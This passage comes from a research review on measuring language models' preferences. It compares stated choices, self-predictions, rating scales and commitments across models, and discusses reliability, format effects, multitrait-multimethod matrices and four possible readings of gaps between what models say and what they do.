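Some of this could be an artefact of differences in the instruments' precision. To check, Hung simulated 200 datasets in which a single set of preferences per model determined the results on all five instruments. The same calculation on these datasets gave 27.8% on average, 36.5% at the 95th percentile and 44.2% at most, so the real result is far outside the range that imprecision would produce. The real result stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung removed any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that didn't fit the verbal scale well.

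The same components give a reliability coefficient:

reliability = M / (M + I/n + R/(n × r))

Here M is the stable difference between models (0.0279), I is the part that depends on the instrument (0.1963), and R is the variation between repeats (0.3279). The number of instruments is n, and the number of repeats is r. With five instruments and five repeats, reliability is 0.348. With one instrument used once, it is 0.051. Doubling the repeats to ten raises it from 0.348 to only 0.378, while doubling the instruments to ten raises it to 0.516. Hung estimates that a reliability of 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individuals, would take about 38 instruments.

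Hung describes 0.348 as the reliability of a model's ranking of the 15 outcomes, but the formula leaves out whatever the models' rankings have in common. If all five models prefer engaging work to deletion, that preference is part of each model's ranking but adds nothing to M. Someone who wants to know what one model prefers, rather than how it differs from the others, should add the shared differences between outcomes to M and the shared differences between instruments to I. Reliability is then about 0.65 for the full design and 0.21 for one instrument used once. Those values are still low, but a single instrument is a better guide to a model's own ranking than 0.051 suggests.

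Reliability also varied widely by outcome. It was highest for human oversight (0.894), so the five models differed in their attitude to it in much the same way whichever instrument Hung used. Criticism (0.769) and the properties of a successor model (0.746) came next. Even for human oversight, one instrument used once would have a reliability of only about 0.36. A repeat of the study would probably find a value somewhat lower than 0.894, because that is the highest of 15 estimates, each based on five models.

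Four outcomes scored zero: weight deletion, reduced computing power, loss of memory and leaving a distressing interaction. The models may still have cared about them. If every model disliked deletion equally, deletion would score zero because there would be no difference between models to detect.

The study's most important limit is that none of its instruments attached a real consequence to a choice. Hung designed one in which a choice would bring a penalty or reward in a behavioural task, but never built it. The study therefore can't show how well stated choices match commitments. It does show that methods without consequences can disagree badly with one another, so it is risky to attribute any particular gap to the consequence.

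There are other reasons for caution. The main analysis left out three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 18.4% of the scored questions and answered zero to every exchange-rate question that Hung could score. Each instrument had only one wording, so the results don't separate the effect of the kind of question from the effect of its phrasing. The instruments also may not all measure the same quantity. The points games test whether a model will give something up to avoid an outcome, while a forced choice only ranks one outcome above another. Some of the 87.6% could come from this difference in what they measure.

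### When a match comes from the format

Forced choice and self-prediction agreed most closely in Hung's study. Averaged over all eight models, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.99. Predicting a choice between two options and making that choice are almost the same task for a language model, so this correlation is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Hung suggests treating the two methods as one instrument.

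The numerical and verbal scales also agreed with each other, correlating at 0.86. But the two families didn't agree, with forced choice correlating at 0.01 with the numerical scale and −0.29 with the verbal one. The negative value may come from an error in the wording of the verbal scale, which Hung couldn't rule out. Someone who had run only forced choice and self-prediction would have found an almost perfect match and had no sign that a different kind of question would give an unrelated ranking.

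A matched comparison of stated choices and commitments keeps the format constant, which is the right way to isolate the effect of a consequence. But a match could then reflect the model's habits when answering A-or-B questions rather than its preferences. Such habits may partly explain the correlations of 0.73 to 0.89 between versions of Anthropic's task prompt, since all the versions offered a choice between two tasks.

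One way to test whether a match comes from the arms' shared format is to run both arms in two formats. In one, the model chooses between two tasks. In the other, it sees one task at a time and either accepts it or ends the session. In the stated arm, the model only says what it would do. If statements and commitments match in both formats, and the two formats lead to similar rankings, the shared format can't easily explain the match. If they match within each format but the formats lead to different rankings, the shared format probably can explain it.

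### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Psychologists have a standard way to separate agreement about a trait from agreement due to a shared method. In 1959 Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics paper that uses the matrix, lists their criteria. Repeated measurements of one trait by one method should correlate most strongly. Measurements of one trait by two different methods should correlate more strongly than measurements of two different traits, even if both traits are measured by the same method.

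*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) provides most of the numbers needed for a small matrix. Contreras asked 25 models 300 questions about typical behaviour, 30 times each, and derived five traits from the answers to the 240 items that were direct statements. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary user requests. People rated 300 of these on the same five traits, and a panel of three language models rated all 2,500.

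The table shows two of the traits. Responsiveness means adapting to the user and engaging with the request, and boldness means being original and opinionated.

| Correlation across the 25 models | Responsiveness | Boldness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report with repeated self-report | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Human ratings with other human ratings | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Self-report with human ratings | 0.18 | 0.10 |
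| Human ratings with ratings by language models | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Models' self-reported boldness and self-reported responsiveness had a correlation of −0.63. A model's self-reported boldness therefore predicts its self-reported responsiveness far better than it predicts how bold people find the model. This is a bad result for self-report by Campbell and Fiske's criteria. The two traits might really be opposed, but then we would expect the human ratings to show the same opposition.

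By contrast, *EviDial* (2026), a study of depression assessment, shows the pattern that Campbell and Fiske wanted. Different methods of measuring the same symptom correlated at 0.738 on average, and different symptoms measured by the same method at 0.309. The paper warns that these correlations don't establish validity on their own.

Unreliable human ratings don't explain most of the gap Contreras found between models' self-reports and human ratings. Correcting for noise in both measures raised the correlation to only 0.26 for responsiveness and 0.14 for boldness. Guardedness, a model's tendency to be cautious and refuse, had the most reliable human ratings of the five traits, but its corrected correlation with self-report was −0.18. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

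Verbosity was the exception, at 0.40 before correction and 0.71 after. With only 25 models, the uncorrected figure isn't distinguishable from zero. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

Contreras also found that self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but at 0.18 with human ratings. Checking the self-reports only against other models could have been misleading, because the self-reports would have looked fairly valid. The difference between the two correlations is only just significant (p = 0.042) and comes from one of five traits, so it may not replicate.

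These are traits rather than preferences between tasks, and the questions used rating scales instead of choices. But a preference study could use the same matrix to compare avoidance of long tasks and taste for creative ones across 20 or more models, measuring each through both stated choices and commitments. Suppose stated avoidance of long tasks correlated at 0.6 with stated taste for creative ones, but only at 0.2 with avoidance of long tasks measured through commitments. The stated scores would then mostly reflect how a model answers questions about itself.

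### When two stated formats disagree

Some gaps appear even between two formats that have no consequences. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) asked models to advise a household on a policy to improve water quality. In one format, the model voted yes or no at annual taxes from $20 to $3,000, payable for five years. In the other, four older models each named the highest tax the household should accept.

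In the vote, where household income was $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted a $3,000 tax every time. When asked for the highest tax it would accept on an income of $100,000, it gave median answers of $575 to $1,650, depending on the policy. GPT-4o mini voted for the $3,000 tax in 87% of cases but named maximums of $400 to $1,200. These votes contradict the stated maximums, and the lower income in the vote makes the contradiction worse.

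A tendency to say yes could explain much of this. Alexander and Kling always listed "No" before "Yes" and plan to test the reverse order. The open-ended answers weren't stable either, since Haiku's were 2.8 times as high when it could reason before naming a figure. All these answers are judgments about a household's interests, not the model's own preferences, but the same tendency could affect a model's answer when a researcher asks it to accept or decline a task.

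Psychologists have studied a second case, involving gambles, in people since the 1970s. Suppose one gamble offers an 80% chance of $10 and another offers a 20% chance of $40, so both are worth $8 on average. People often choose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one.

Language models' choices and prices also conflict. When a researcher offered 28 such pairs of gambles to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, the two conflicted 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. Most of these conflicts followed the usual human pattern, in which people choose the safer gamble but price the riskier one higher. At the lowest settings, this pattern accounted for 38.9 of the 48.4 percentage points.

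The choices and prices came from separate conversations, so the contradiction rate combines two probabilities. If a model chooses the safer gamble with probability p, and prices it higher with probability q, the rate is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.35, this is 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59. At least |p − q| = 0.45 of the answers must conflict, however they are paired. This minimum averaged 34.2% across the pairs in the experiment at the lowest reasoning settings and 27.1% at the highest. Noise also raises the minimum, because two sets of ten independent 50–50 choices differ by about 18 points on average, but that is too little to explain the whole result.

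The human evidence is less clear than it once seemed. O'Donoghue and colleagues re-examined 323 experiments from earlier research, along with 424 others that recorded choices and valuations from the same people. In about 70–80% of the experiments, people looked more cautious when choosing than when pricing. Yet under the researchers' strictest assumptions about noise and differences between people, 80–90% were still consistent with stable preferences.

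When each person's choices were linked to that person's valuations, the hypothesis of stable preferences was rejected in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. The shifts went in each direction about equally often, so the familiar claim that people are more cautious when choosing than when valuing didn't hold in general. Overall percentages had hidden both the instability and its lack of a consistent direction, which is a good reason for preference studies to publish results for each item as well as overall rates of choice.

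### Four readings of a gap

When a model passes the checks but says it prefers one task and commits to another, one reading is that the commitment better reflects its preference. People who delegate work to a model care about what it does, and making a commitment is something it does. Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves, so a model can learn to say that it loves creative work without becoming any more likely to choose it. Wang and colleagues consider reliance on stated preferences one of the two main weaknesses of research on AI preferences. Contreras argues that claims about a model's caution or helpfulness should be based on samples of its behaviour, not on its self-description.

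A sceptic could accept all this and still ask why the letter a model writes on the first line should reveal more when the model is also told to do the task. Developers train how models do tasks as well as how they talk, and position bias affects enacted choices too. Nobody has shown that a model loses anything by doing the task it likes less. Alexander and Kling leave criterion validity out of their assessment for the related reason that the model never pays. On this view, both methods measure the same preference imperfectly, and neither should be the standard for judging the other.

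The two methods might also measure two real but different dispositions. Someone can sincerely rate novels above television and still watch television every evening. Her ratings predict which books she gives to friends, and her habits predict what she will do tonight. Similarly, a model's stated choices might predict what it recommends, while its commitments predict which work it takes on. Zhou and Ackerman found that consistent choices didn't improve a model's writing, which fits this reading because it suggests that choice and effort depend on different things.

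However, a gap may come from a poor measure rather than a separate disposition. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people said which qualities they valued in AI responses and then rated responses. Their priorities had almost no relation to their ratings when the researchers measured the qualities from features of the text, but a positive relation when the researchers used other participants' perceptions of those qualities. If a model says it likes creative tasks but commits to those that a researcher has labelled uncreative, the label may be wrong.

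The last interpretation is that the model has no stable preference. Psychologists who study gambles have often concluded that people construct preferences in response to the question. The case may be stronger for language models, which learn from text by millions of people with different tastes and could draw on a different pattern for each prompt. A model could answer consistently within one format and still have no stable preference. Lin uses the term "measurement phantom" for a statistical regularity that researchers mistake for a psychological trait.

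A model without a preference doesn't necessarily answer at random. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that an indifferent model should give each of two options half the probability if it has no position bias. A model that is near 50% in both arms may therefore be indifferent. If it names the clues 95% of the time and commits to sorting 95% of the time, it isn't indifferent in either arm. Two separate dispositions, or a preference created by the prompt, would explain that result much better than noise would.

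### Evidence that would separate the readings

The four readings make different predictions about behaviour that neither arm has measured. A researcher could give the model a queue of tasks, tell it that other agents will do whatever it leaves, and record which task it opens first. The researcher could also record which tasks the model praises or suggests in ordinary conversation.

| Reading | Expected result |
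|---|---|
| Commitments are nearer the truth | Commitments predict the queue well, and stated choices add nothing |
| Neither is privileged | Both predict the queue about equally well, and their average does better than either |
| They measure different dispositions | Commitments predict the queue, stated choices predict the conversation, and both results survive rewording |
| There is no stable preference | Neither predicts much outside its own format |

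The new behaviour shouldn't share a format with either arm, because a shared format could produce another 0.99. Choosing from a queue resembles a commitment more than it does a survey, so that test would favour commitments. A fairer test would include decisions with real effects that resemble neither, such as which tasks the model hands to another agent when it can keep only some of them. If stated choices predicted those decisions and commitments did not, it would be hard to maintain that stated choices are only talk. If stated choices predicted nothing but conversation, the first and third readings would differ only over whether a disposition to talk in a certain way counts as a preference.

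Changing the preference would be a more direct test. Lin cites the view that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. A researcher could train a copy of a model to choose crossword clues when it has to write them, without asking what it prefers. After training, the researcher would ask. If the model's stated choices also shifted towards clues, the two methods would seem to measure something in common. If only its commitments shifted, the case for separate dispositions would be stronger. Researchers have changed which tasks models completed by altering the models' internal activity. They could run a similar test by asking the altered models what they prefer.

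Models may also have stable preferences about some things and not others. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 named favourite topics and then usually went first to the room that contained them, which is hard to reconcile with the view that models have no stable preferences. They could still have no stable preference between writing metaphors and expanding acronyms, and a study that pooled all its items would average the two cases.
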